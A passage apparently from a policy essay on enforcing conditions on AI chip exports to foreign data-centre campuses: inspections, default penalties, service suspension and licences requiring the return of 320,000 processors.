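| The government expels the inspectors | Suppliers demand the chips back and monitor the sites by satellite and other intelligence | The campuses keep running and still find foreign customers |

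Once the inspectorate has established the facts, each penalty should take effect by default, so that the supplier with the largest order at stake cannot delay it. The text should also set out in advance what the buyer must do to have deliveries restored. Otherwise, a government that had already lost its next shipment would have little reason to readmit the inspectors.

The second response will be awkward when the affected halls serve American companies. Humain's American customer, for example, would press Washington to end the dispute quickly. Contracts should therefore let operators suspend service during an inspection dispute, and customers should arrange backup capacity elsewhere.

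The demand to return chips follows the nuclear guidelines. Nobody could collect 320,000 processors from an unwilling state, but a licence that required their return would make keeping them a breach of contract. Banks, insurers and foreign customers might then avoid the campus even while its chips still worked.
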